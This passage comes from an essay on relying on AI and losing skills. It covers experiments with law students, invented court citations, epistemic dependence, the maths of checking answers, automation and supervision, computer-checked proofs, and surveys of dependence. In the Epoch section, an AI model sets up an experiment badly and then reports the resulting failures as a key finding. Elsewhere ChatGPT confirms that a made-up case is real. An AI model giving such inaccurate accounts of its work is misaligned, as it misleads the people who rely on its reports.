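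Experiments with law students have mostly measured the written work they produce. In one from 2023, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz had 60 students do four legal tasks, with or without GPT-4. AI made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. In 2025 Schwarcz and another group of colleagues gave upper-level students six tasks and newer tools. Some used o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and others used Vincent AI, which draws its answers from a legal database. Both tools improved quality as well as speed. Students using o1-preview also included more invented material than students without AI, while those using Vincent AI included about the same amount.

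Both experiments measured performance (Y), not learning (ΔK). The results would give a partner good reason to let juniors use the AI tools. A test of learning would have juniors do a task like the grape example without AI.

### Cases that never existed

Court cases offer plainer evidence of lawyers accepting a chatbot's output. In 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Their filing relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research had been unable to find the full text of one of them. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and the answer was yes.

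He had practised law for about thirty years, so never-skilling can't explain his mistake. He knew how to read a case but didn't insist on having the text. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a very junior barrister who had cited five non-existent cases in a dispute over housing a homeless man. She denied having used a chatbot, but the court didn't accept her account of where the cases came from. It also raised questions about the people who had trained and supervised her and certified her as ready to practise.

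Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material of this kind. It had passed 500 decisions by the end of 2025 and was growing by several a day. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves and had no legal training. The database also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many invented cases go unnoticed.

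An invented case is about the easiest error to catch, since anyone with a legal database can search for the name. Lawyers caught citing one have skipped even that check. But the absence of invented cases doesn't show that a lawyer read the cases cited. A junior whose software links only to real decisions can hand in a memo with no false citations without having read any of the decisions.

### Rules and evidence

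Courts mostly apply an existing rule to filings drafted with AI. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, whoever or whatever drafted it. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers using generative AI must understand its limits, check its output to a degree that suits the task, and supervise the juniors who use it. Some judges have gone further, including one in Texas who in 2023 began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. A few law schools now also require AI training, including Case Western Reserve University, which introduced a compulsory course for first-year law students in 2025.

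Medicine has fewer firm rules for trainees. Pedersen and colleagues mention a new curriculum on AI from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. US medical schools lack standardised guidelines, judging by the title of a 2026 paper by Knopf and colleagues cited in *AI as Teammate* (2026). *Flight rules for clinical AI* tentatively proposes that hospitals restrict trainees' access to AI until they have shown basic competence. Abdulnour and colleagues propose DEFT-AI, a set of prompts for supervisors. As Hill explains it in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, the supervisor first asks the trainee how she reasoned and what she asked the AI, then asks for the evidence on both sides. Trainees would again have to defend their diagnoses, though one who has already read the AI's answer may find it hard to say what she would have thought without it.

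Doctors are already being held responsible for how they use AI. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about misuse of AI. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and not to accept one merely because the system made it.

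There is little evidence that any of this protects trainees' skills. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course and still followed bad advice. The number of invented citations kept rising after courts began to punish them, but more people were also using AI, so the penalties may have prevented many more. The London court said that guidance alone was not enough and that the profession's leaders had to do more to ensure lawyers followed it.

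Most of the legal rules also protect the court and the client rather than the junior's education. She could comply by confirming that *Goddard* and *Anjou* are real and that one passenger lost and the other won, without asking why it mattered that the banana skin was black.

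## When is it safe to rely on an answer one does not understand?

Even a lawyer who reads both banana-skin cases takes much on trust. She doesn't check that the publisher printed the judgments correctly, and if an engineer testifies about how slippery a platform was, she probably couldn't redo his calculations. In his 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, as long as one has good reason to think that an expert has the evidence. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment alone.

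If Hardwig is right, the insurance analyst does nothing wrong merely by accepting an answer whose reasons she can't follow. But she needs grounds for trusting the source. She can judge a surgeon by his training, his record and whether his colleagues agree with him, and he could lose his licence for bad practice. She may know how well a chatbot does on published tests, but she seldom knows how often it is right about conflicting medical trials.

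Hardwig's experts could also give their reasons if someone asked. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes relying on a source that is usually right from grasping the reasons oneself, and argues that language models provide reliability without that grasp. If professionals stop working through the reasons because the machine is reliable, Hila expects fewer people to understand the reasons that everyone else depends on. This might do harm if a whole profession did it, though one analyst would make little difference. Hila assumed that models only pass on what people have already worked out, but AI systems now prove new theorems. If anything, this makes the worry more serious, because people may rely on a result that nobody has ever understood.

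A more radical defence of reliance is that a tool can be part of a person's thinking. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook and looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art in New York when he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it counts as part of his mind. Taking it away to see what he "really" knows would seem unfair, and one could object in the same way to an unassisted test for someone who always has a chatbot.

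But Otto had accepted every address before he wrote it down, whereas the analyst first sees the paragraph about knee injections on her screen. (Clark and Chalmers weren't sure whether prior acceptance was essential.) Counting the chatbot as part of her mind also wouldn't make its answers right, just as Otto would get lost if he had copied down the wrong street. Counting it that way may change what counts as losing an ability, but she would still have to ask whether the chatbot is reliable and whether she will have it when she needs it.

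### The calculator comparison

People who defend AI in schools often point out that calculators did not end mathematics. In the 1970s, some teachers feared that children would be unable to "count if their calculator batteries ever go dead", according to *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). Four later meta-analyses found small to moderate effects, mostly positive, and no general loss of skill. Students gained most when teachers designed lessons around the calculator. Those who practised with one but took tests without it gained little and lost nothing. By contrast, the Turkish students who practised with a plain chatbot did worse on their test than those who had only a textbook.

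*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) gives two reasons why calculators did little harm beyond weakening mental arithmetic: students learned the basic operations before using a calculator for them, and a calculator can't do much except calculate. In an example from Voinea and colleagues, a calculator can add and divide the numbers on a restaurant bill, but the friends splitting the bill have to decide which numbers to add and why they should divide. A chatbot can do all of that from a photograph of the bill.

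Both papers also argue that calculators are more reliable than chatbots. If someone enters the right numbers, a calculator gives the right result, and it gives no answer to questions outside its range. A chatbot answers almost anything in the same confident prose. This contrast is fading for school mathematics as models improve, but it remains for open questions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that one of the newest models still falls well behind people on parts of many tasks. This unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. Users who can't say where a tool tends to fail will find it hard to decide when to check it.

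The history of calculators is good evidence about handing over a step with fixed rules, but much weaker evidence about handing over a judgement on five conflicting trials.

### What checking is worth

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Someone who accepts every answer also gets 90. Someone else checks them all, spots half of the ten errors, and solves half of the questions on which she spotted one. On average she corrects 2.5 errors and ends up with 92.5 right answers, assuming that she never rejects a right one. If a is the AI's accuracy, s is the share of its errors that she spots and r is the share of those that she can put right, her accuracy is

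a + (1 − a) × s × r.

As the AI's error rate falls, the gain shrinks proportionally. The table keeps s and r at one half and assumes she spends five minutes checking each answer, or 500 minutes in total.

| Right answers from the AI alone | Right answers after checking | Gain | Minutes of checking per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85 | 5 | 100 |
| 90 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 200 |
| 95 | 96.25 | 1.25 | 400 |
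| 99 | 99.25 | 0.25 | 2,000 |

These assumptions are generous. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected only about a fifth of its wrong answers. At that rate, she would go from 90 to 91. The few errors a very good AI makes may also be the hardest to spot.

People sometimes reject right answers too. If she rejected five of the 90 right answers and could solve only half of those questions herself, she would lose 2.5 right answers and be back at 90. With an AI that is right 99 times in 100, she would lose, on average, twice as much by wrongly rejecting a single answer as she gained from all her checking.

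Counting right answers treats every error as equally bad. Suppose each error costs $50 and her time costs $60 an hour, so that checking 100 answers costs $500. If the AI makes ten errors and she spots five, she saves at most $250, so she would do better to accept everything. Now suppose one of the ten errors would lead the insurer to refuse a valid claim, at a cost of $10,000. She has an even chance of spotting it, so checking prevents about $5,200 in losses on average. She doesn't need to know the right answer to prevent the $10,000 loss, because she can hold the claim back and ask a doctor.

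A more accurate AI makes checking unnecessary only if it also makes fewer of the costly errors. If it makes one error in 100 answers and that error costs $10,000, checking all 100 still saves $5,000 on average. If only one in a hundred of its errors is that serious, the average saving falls to about $75, far less than the cost of the user's time. But she can often tell from the question alone which cases involve a lot of money. If there are ten of those, she can check only those for $50.

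### Who will be able to supervise the machine?

The calculation assumes that the analyst will still spot half of the errors after years of letting the AI do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the analyst might not. She was writing about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators had to watch for unusual problems and step in. Stepping in took more skill than the routine work, but the operators no longer did the routine work that had built their skill. Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience.

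Her argument, applied to any automated system, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To supervise the system, people need the skill to notice and correct its mistakes.
2. They gain and keep this skill by doing the work themselves.
3. Automation takes that work away from them.
4. So automation makes people worse at supervising it.

Osano restates the argument for the case of AI as "verification instability" and adds a condition to the first premise. Some checks are bounded: a person can easily confirm the answer without being able to produce it. For example, a student wants to know which lists of numbers are merely stretched by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), where a matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list into another. A chatbot says that this matrix stretches (1, 1) to three times its length. She calculates 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 from the first row and 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 from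 the second, so the result is (3, 3) and the chatbot is right. She can check this without knowing how to find such lists.

Other checks are unbounded. If the chatbot says that a population will keep growing exponentially, the student can confirm its arithmetic, but she cannot find out by substitution whether growth should level off instead. Judging that takes nearly as much competence as choosing the model herself. Osano thinks it may take even more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. The argument is therefore strongest for modelling, research and other open-ended work, where people may also find AI most useful.

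The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. Osano cites a finding by Annie and John Selden that undergraduates can be poor judges of whether an argument proves a theorem, partly because they go by its format and symbols. Among the radiologists who read mammograms with false suggestions, those with more experience were also better at resisting the suggestions.

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from aviation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots on flying skills that automation had largely taken over. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports that the skills pilots seldom practised had declined, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures. Karny and colleagues, however, found no sign that people had lost skill or learned anything after getting AI help with a task that required a series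 of decisions.

The third premise depends on what the AI leaves for people to do. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with an AI assistant ran into fewer errors than those without one, and fell furthest behind them on questions about debugging, the skill they would need to supervise the assistant. But none of these experiments followed people who supervised an AI for years and then had to catch its mistakes, so the evidence supports each premise separately, in different kinds of work.

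To address the problem, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a while in each shift, or practise on simulators if that was impractical. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

### Does checking with AI teach people to check?

Supervisors might also keep their skill by checking an AI's work, if checking is good practice. Trattner examines this for people who judge whether claims are true, and finds that most research measures how well they do while they still have the AI's help. In one exception, Rani and colleagues had people discuss claims with an AI over four weeks. The discussions improved people's judgments at the time, but the judgments they made before getting help did not improve over the four weeks. Their accuracy on new claims straight after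 using the AI fell from week to week. This is discouraging, but the study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder claims could explain the fall.

Trattner proposes a better test with four groups. One group would see the AI's verdict first, and another would have to judge the evidence before seeing the verdict. A third would practise without AI, and a fourth would do something unrelated. All four would later judge new claims without AI. Comparing the AI groups with the third group would show what people give up by practising with AI, and comparing them with the fourth would show whether AI practice is better than none. Trattner's own study of the question was too imprecise to settle it.

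*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), a second paper by the same researcher, tries to explain when people would learn. Suppose an advertisement says that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, but the only trial tested trained athletes. The AI concludes that the evidence is insufficient. A person who copies this verdict learns something about one drink, while someone who asks whether the trial studied the right people practises a rule that also works for claims about reading apps and knee injections.

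In the theory, people check less as they come to believe that the AI is reliable. Their belief is a weighted average of what someone told them and what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (κ × ρ₀ + m) / (κ + n).

Here ρ₀ is the reliability a person is told the AI has, κ is the number of observed verdicts that this statement counts for, n is the number of verdicts she has seen, and m is the number of those that were right. If she is told that an AI is right 80% of the time, gives this the weight of ten verdicts, and then sees 40 verdicts that are all right, her estimate rises to (8 + 40) / 50, or 96%. She now has little reason to check. But each attempt to check helps her understand the rule, even if she gets it wrong, whereas reading an explanation afterwards without having tried helps only a little.

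An AI that is always right could therefore teach people less than one that is sometimes wrong. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox. The difference should disappear when people can't answer by copying, for instance if they have to say which change to the sports-drink trial would alter the verdict.

So far only computer simulations support the theory, and they mostly work out what its assumptions imply. The theory also covers only practice in which people receive a correct explanation from an independent source after every claim, which the analyst would rarely get at work. Trattner admits that the assumption about explanations is least plausible for beginners, who often learn well from worked examples. Some related evidence fits the theory. In experiments by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina on judging the nutrients in meals, people learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation.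 When they made a decision and then saw a recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right.

### A counterexample that computers checked

In mathematics, a different machine can sometimes do the checking. The student's matrix keeps multiples of (1, 1) on the same line, which mathematicians call an invariant subspace. With complex numbers, every matrix has at least one such line. For decades, mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds for infinite lists of numbers whose squares add up to a finite total. They asked whether every rule that respects addition and scaling, and never stretches a list by more than a fixed factor, maps some smaller part of the space into itself.

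On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that an internal Claude model found the proof. The model constructed a rule as the limit of a sequence of simpler rules based on ever larger finite spaces, then showed that assuming the rule has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument.

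They also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones. Experts can miss a gap that Lean would reject. In 2013 two specialists, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen, announced a proof of the opposite answer, then withdrew it after someone found a gap a few days later.

With Lean, a person can know that a theorem is true without understanding why, but somebody still has to understand what the theorem says. A computer can establish that the Lean statement follows from the axioms. In this case, though, no program confirmed that the statement matched the one in the paper, and the two versions differ slightly in how they construct the rule. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself unpacked the definitions and found that the Lean statement is about the original problem.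 A program can also make this comparison for a famous theorem with a standard wording. When Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the version in Lean's main library.

The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked. Developers have fixed it, and the invariant subspace proof uses a version of Lean released after the fix. Go Check Yourself also ran that proof through three checkers written in different programming languages, so a single bug is very unlikely to have made all three accept a faulty proof.

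This weakens Bainbridge's argument as applied to formal mathematics, because establishing that a proof is right does not require the skill to find it. But many mathematicians want more from a proof than assurance that it is right.

### What mathematicians still want

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why the theorem is true and gives them ideas to use elsewhere. In the past, a logical proof was usually intelligible too, because nobody could write a long and complicated one without first grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce logical proofs that people cannot understand. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, De Toffoli and Duede called the result an answer and reserved the word "solution" for a proof that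 mathematicians can understand. This is partly a dispute about words, since a checked proof does settle whether a theorem is true. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, says it wants a proof for "not only certitude, but also understanding".

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that people who don't understand a subject often ask the wrong question, so even a correct answer may not help them. An engineer might ask whether an equation always has a solution when she needs to know whether her computer can approximate one. Cohn also complains that AI solutions are often messy and needlessly complicated, which makes them slow and unpleasant to read. Quanta Magazine reports a similar complaint from the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who called a nearly 100-page paper written with Claude "so poorly written".

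A result can be useful to people who do not understand why it is true, so Cohn goes too far in saying that understanding and usefulness are inseparable. Mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and a physicist who needs to know whether every operator has an invariant subspace can now stop looking for a proof that it does. Mathematicians need the reasons when they want to go further, for instance to work out which kinds of operator do have invariant subspaces. The analyst is in the same position when the sixth knee study arrives.

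They can still get those reasons from a proof that AI found. The mathematician Terence Tao spent more than an hour on video reading the five pages line by line. Lausson (2026) reports in *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* that Tao accepted the proof but was wary of relying on computer verification. Nobody will read the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that way, because it is 13 million lines long. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving mathematicians academic credit for a "motivated explanation", one that helps people understand a result, as they have always received for proving one. If AI keeps finding proofs faster than people can understand them, good explanations will become scarcer than proofs.

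### Research without a proof checker

Most research questions have no equivalent of Lean. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models met 65% of the criteria that the group applies to its employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones, but nobody at Epoch would have accepted any of this work without revision.

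One of the mistakes shows why such work is hard to check. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. Every number in that report could be correct, so to catch the mistake, a reader would have to suspect that so many empty answers came from a faulty set-up. Someone who has run such experiments is much more likely to suspect this.

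In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. In research tasks, they struggled to pick out the key findings. This matters for anyone who relies on a synthesis, because most of the work of synthesis is choosing what to report. The test covers one organisation's work, judged by its own standards, and models are improving quickly. Epoch has already dropped a basic chart-making task, whose output a colleague can check at a glance, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

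Handing the checking to another AI helps less here than in mathematics. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the ratings agreed with them considerably more, about as much as human peer reviewers agree with one another. Machines can therefore learn some of this judgement, but the scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, and their approval doesn't make an idea right. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test where researchers could measure success directly. AI agents tried to invent a new method for training models and achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a method that people had devised.

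### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

Before relying on an answer, a person can ask how hard it would be to check, how serious a mistake would be, who would be responsible for it, and whether she will need the skill herself. The table applies these questions to four cases.

| Case | Checking the answer | If it is wrong | Who answers for it | Is the skill needed later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
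| Tourist's plan for a Saturday in Lisbon | A few minutes with the timetable | Half an hour lost | The tourist | No |
| Physicist who uses the invariant subspace result | Computers have checked the proof, so she needs to understand only the statement | Wasted research | The physicist | Only if she wants to extend the result |
| Analyst's paragraph on knee injections | Hours of reading trials | Patients may not get a treatment that works | The analyst and the insurer | Yes, when new studies arrive |
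| Trainee's AI assessment of chest pain | A scan and a senior doctor's opinion | The patient could die | The doctors and the hospital | Yes, with every similar patient |

The first question is how much time and competence it takes to check whether an answer is right. Osano proposes that students hand over only work that they can verify themselves. This is a sensible rule for a university course, but it is too strict elsewhere, because it would also stop people from trusting their doctors. Outside the classroom, the check can come from another competent person or a reliable procedure. The analyst could compare the chatbot's answer with a recent review by independent experts, which might take ten minutes instead of a day. If the two disagree, she has to read the trials.

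Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer should consider both how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone would notice it. A tourist given the wrong tram information will find out at the stop. But if an insurer wrongly refuses a patient an injection because of an AI's summary, the patient may never learn that the evidence was better than the summary suggested, and the insurer may repeat the mistake for years.

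Responsibility matters because a chatbot can't take any. A surgeon who gives the analyst bad advice shares the blame and may lose his licence. If she takes the same advice from a chatbot, she and her employer bear all the blame, so she should be able to defend the conclusion to the doctor who objects.

An answer can be safe to rely on even when the person using it still needs to learn to reach it alone. Software that is right about chest pain 99 times in 100 may be the best guide for today's patient, but the trainee still needs to learn to make the diagnosis without it. Not everyone has to keep every skill. An insurer with ten analysts may need only three who can read a trial critically, but it has to choose them and give them trials to read, even in weeks when accepting the AI's answer would be cheaper.

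## Does reliance grow into lasting dependence?

Suppose the insurer never chooses its three analysts. For five years all ten paste their trials into a chatbot, and then one day the service goes down. One analyst reads the trials herself and finishes her memo by evening. A colleague opens the first trial and no longer knows what to look for. At a rival insurer, the people who could read a trial retired years ago, and everyone hired since has always used the chatbot.

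In the strict sense, dependence is reliance that persists because a person or institution can no longer do the work acceptably without the tool. People also use the word for habits like that of the analyst who grumbled, which she can break with one slow day. Her colleague is dependent in the strict sense, having lost an ability. So is the rival insurer, which has nobody who can do the work. None of its current employees has lost a skill, but the ones who had it left and the new ones never learned it.

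| What people call dependence | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Habit | The same people use AI more as time passes, even where it doesn't help them or after they have tried to cut down |
| Loss of ability | People do worse on unassisted tests than they used to, and a similar group without AI does not |
| An institution without people who can do the work | Over several years, fewer and fewer employees can do the work unaided, and the institution fails to hire or train others |

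Most research on dependence relies on questionnaires, which can say something about habits but very little about ability.

### From trust to need

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a habit could turn into a loss of ability through a "cognitive debt cycle". If the chatbot's first few answers turned out well, the analyst would trust it and start using it for every set of trials without asking herself whether she needed to. Since an answer would always be ready, she would stop pausing over results that don't fit together. Reading trials alone would then become slower and more unpleasant for lack of practice, so she would need the chatbot more than before.

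To test part of this, they surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities in spring 2025. The students rated how much they trusted generative AI and how routinely they used it for coursework. They also rated their own reflection (noticing gaps in what they understand), their need to understand why things work, and their critical thinking.

Students who trusted AI more also used it more. By the model's estimate, a student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. The last estimate is published as −0.21, but its margin of error runs from 0.09 to 0.34, probably because of a sign error.

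Choudhuri and colleagues also report that the links were about the same for advanced students as for beginners, and for students who had used AI a lot as for those who hadn't. This counts against the hope that students become careful users with experience. But each comparison split a fairly small sample in two and could have missed a difference, so experience might still help somewhat. Students who liked technology, felt confident with computers and didn't mind risk used AI more, so the model predicts less reflection for them too.

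The survey didn't cover the last step of the cycle, in which less reflection would make people need the tool more. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest this step only as a possibility. Liu and colleagues reported reduced persistence, which gives it some support if the effect lasts.

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom. Those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich estimates that cognitive offloading accounts for about 60% of this association, meaning that heavy users hand over more mental work, and people who do so score lower.

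Gerlich's much-cited survey is weak evidence about chatbots. Gerlich recruited people through social media, and nearly half of them had doctorates. Part of the critical thinking score came from self-ratings, and "AI tools" included virtual assistants as well as chatbots. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and another gives it as −0.68. AI use would account for 24% of the variation in scores in the first case and 46% in the second. In a *Correction* that September, Gerlich replaced a different table, which had appeared twice by mistake, but both correlations are still in the corrected article.

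### Which came first?

Even a perfect survey couldn't show that AI use made people less reflective if they answered it only once. For example, a school might have 100 students, half of whom like puzzling things out and half of whom don't. If ten of the students who like it and forty of those who don't used a chatbot every day, a survey would find that 80% of daily users dislike puzzling things out, compared with 20% of everyone else, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

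A heavy workload could produce the same pattern by giving students less time to reflect and more reason to use AI. More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem, because researchers who model trust as leading to use, and use as leading to less reflection, choose those directions in advance. The data will often fit just as well with some of them reversed. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, although they often write about "effects".

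Other researchers have proposed different causal orders. In *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students*, a survey of 428 students in China, low confidence in one's academic ability comes first, then stress, then dependence on AI. In *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning*, students first find AI useful, then regulate their own learning less and procrastinate more, and then become dependent. A student with three late essays and a fear of failing would fit both accounts, as well as Choudhuri and colleagues' cycle.

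The associations are also often much smaller than the 0.66 for reflection. In *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students*, students who scored one standard deviation higher on dependency rated their own learning less than a tenth of a standard deviation lower. *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students* describes the links between dependence and critical thinking as consistently weak to small.

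To find out whether reliance on AI or low confidence comes first, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. For *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* (2026), Du and Yu surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature at three universities four times between February and November 2025. The students rated how much they relied on AI for literary writing, such as poems and short stories, and how confident they were in their ability to write it themselves.

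Du and Yu separated each student's usual levels of confidence and reliance on AI from her ups and downs around them. If a student is always unconfident and always relies on AI, it is impossible to tell which causes which. But if her confidence drops below its usual level in April and her reliance rises above its usual level in September, the order is some evidence about which causes which.

Du and Yu found that students whose confidence had dropped tended to rely on AI more at the next survey. A drop of one standard deviation predicted a rise in reliance of 0.28. In the other direction, a rise in reliance predicted a drop in confidence of only 0.09, which could be due to chance. Du and Yu do not conclude that reliance is harmless, because they calculate that their survey had only a 53% chance of detecting an effect that small.

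Reliance didn't grow either. It averaged 2.96 or 2.97 on a five-point scale in all four surveys. When a student relied on AI more than usual, an estimated third or so of the increase remained at the next survey, so these increases seem to fade rather than build.

But ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by the first survey, and a habit a student had already formed would count as part of her usual level. Nine months may also be too short, and about a quarter of the students had dropped out by the end. Most importantly, Du and Yu measured confidence rather than ability, and nobody asked the students to write a story without AI. A student could lose confidence after a harsh comment while writing as well as ever, or stay confident while her writing got worse.

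The ALEKS records cover a longer period, but they don't show whether individual students came to rely on AI more. Rismanchian and colleagues estimated the fall in study time by averaging over whichever students were working on a topic in a given quarter, so the steady fall could just mean that more students started using AI.

### Losing a skill and losing the capacity to think

Any loss may be limited to the skills people hand over. In a short review, *Is AI making us stupid?* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Cash, Kelly and colleagues distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as selective attention and working memory (holding a few things in mind while using them). They expect people who hand a skill over completely to learn it poorly or lose it, and cite the Turkish maths experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study.

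They think basic abilities may be more resilient, because research on "brain training" has shown that deliberate training hardly raises them. People who practise a memory game get better at the game but not much better at remembering other things. They suggest that offloading may not lower these abilities much either.

This doesn't quite follow, since an ability can be hard to improve but easy to damage. One sleepless night impairs attention, though no amount of training improves it much. A better reason for optimism is that people use these abilities all day. An analyst who never reads a trial still has to follow conversations and find her exit on the motorway. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, and they leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could lower them.

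The reflection that Choudhuri and colleagues asked about doesn't fit either category well, because it is partly a willingness to use one's abilities. Someone might keep an excellent working memory but no longer want to use it on five conflicting trials. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's attitudes to thinking as an unanswered question.

### Is it a disorder?

Some researchers propose heavy reliance as a possible mental disorder. They use names such as "generative AI dependency" and "generative AI addiction" for compulsive use that interferes with the rest of a person's life. Neither the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* nor the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* includes it as a diagnosis.

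In 2025 Adalia Goh, Andree Hartanto and Nadyanna Majeed published a questionnaire for measuring generative AI dependency. The same year, in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Critics accept that some questionnaires of this kind are well constructed but doubt that they measure one coherent thing.

The critics have a point about the questions researchers ask. *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* defines dependency as a pattern that may include difficulty completing academic tasks without AI, less confidence when AI is unavailable, and difficulty cutting down. A programmer could report the first two and be content, just as a short-sighted driver could about her glasses. Difficulty cutting down is much closer to what people usually mean by addiction. If a questionnaire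 adds the answers together, the contented programmer could get the same score as someone who badly wants to stop.

Du and Yu avoided some of this confusion. They adapted questions from existing scales but left out those about emotional attachment and withdrawal, because they wanted to know how much of the writing students handed over, which is also what matters for over-delegation. Someone who feels no compulsion to use a chatbot, and so isn't addicted to it, can still lose the ability to read a medical trial.

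### Who will train the next expert?

A person who has lost a skill can often relearn it if someone can teach her, but an institution will find relearning harder if the people who could teach it are gone.

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. A senior analyst may feel that something is wrong with a trial before she can say what. Juniors pick up this knowledge by working with her, and in exchange they have traditionally done her routine work for modest wages. Several economists worry that AI will end this arrangement by doing the routine work instead.

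*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models the bargain between one expert and one apprentice. AI makes the apprentice less useful because it does her basic tasks almost for free. As Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026), "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which increases the gain from training.

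In the *Training in the Age of AI* model, the outcome depends on how much a trained person produces with AI compared with what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), the apprenticeship is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Suppose a trained analyst using AI does work worth $300 an hour and AI alone does work worth $100. The ratio is 3, so the apprenticeship is still at least as profitable. If AI improves until its work is worth $150 and hers is still worth $300, the ratio drops to 2. The expert then has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end apprenticeships. A later version of the paper compares the trained person with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, but the threshold is the same. The exact threshold depends on the model's assumptions, so it isn't a sound basis for an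 employer's training plans.

Paying for training is risky for employers. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that a bank that spends millions on training analysts may lose them to a competitor that spent nothing. Law firms have avoided this problem because a first-year associate can bring in $400 to $600 an hour by reviewing contracts while she learns. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to find another way to pay for her training.

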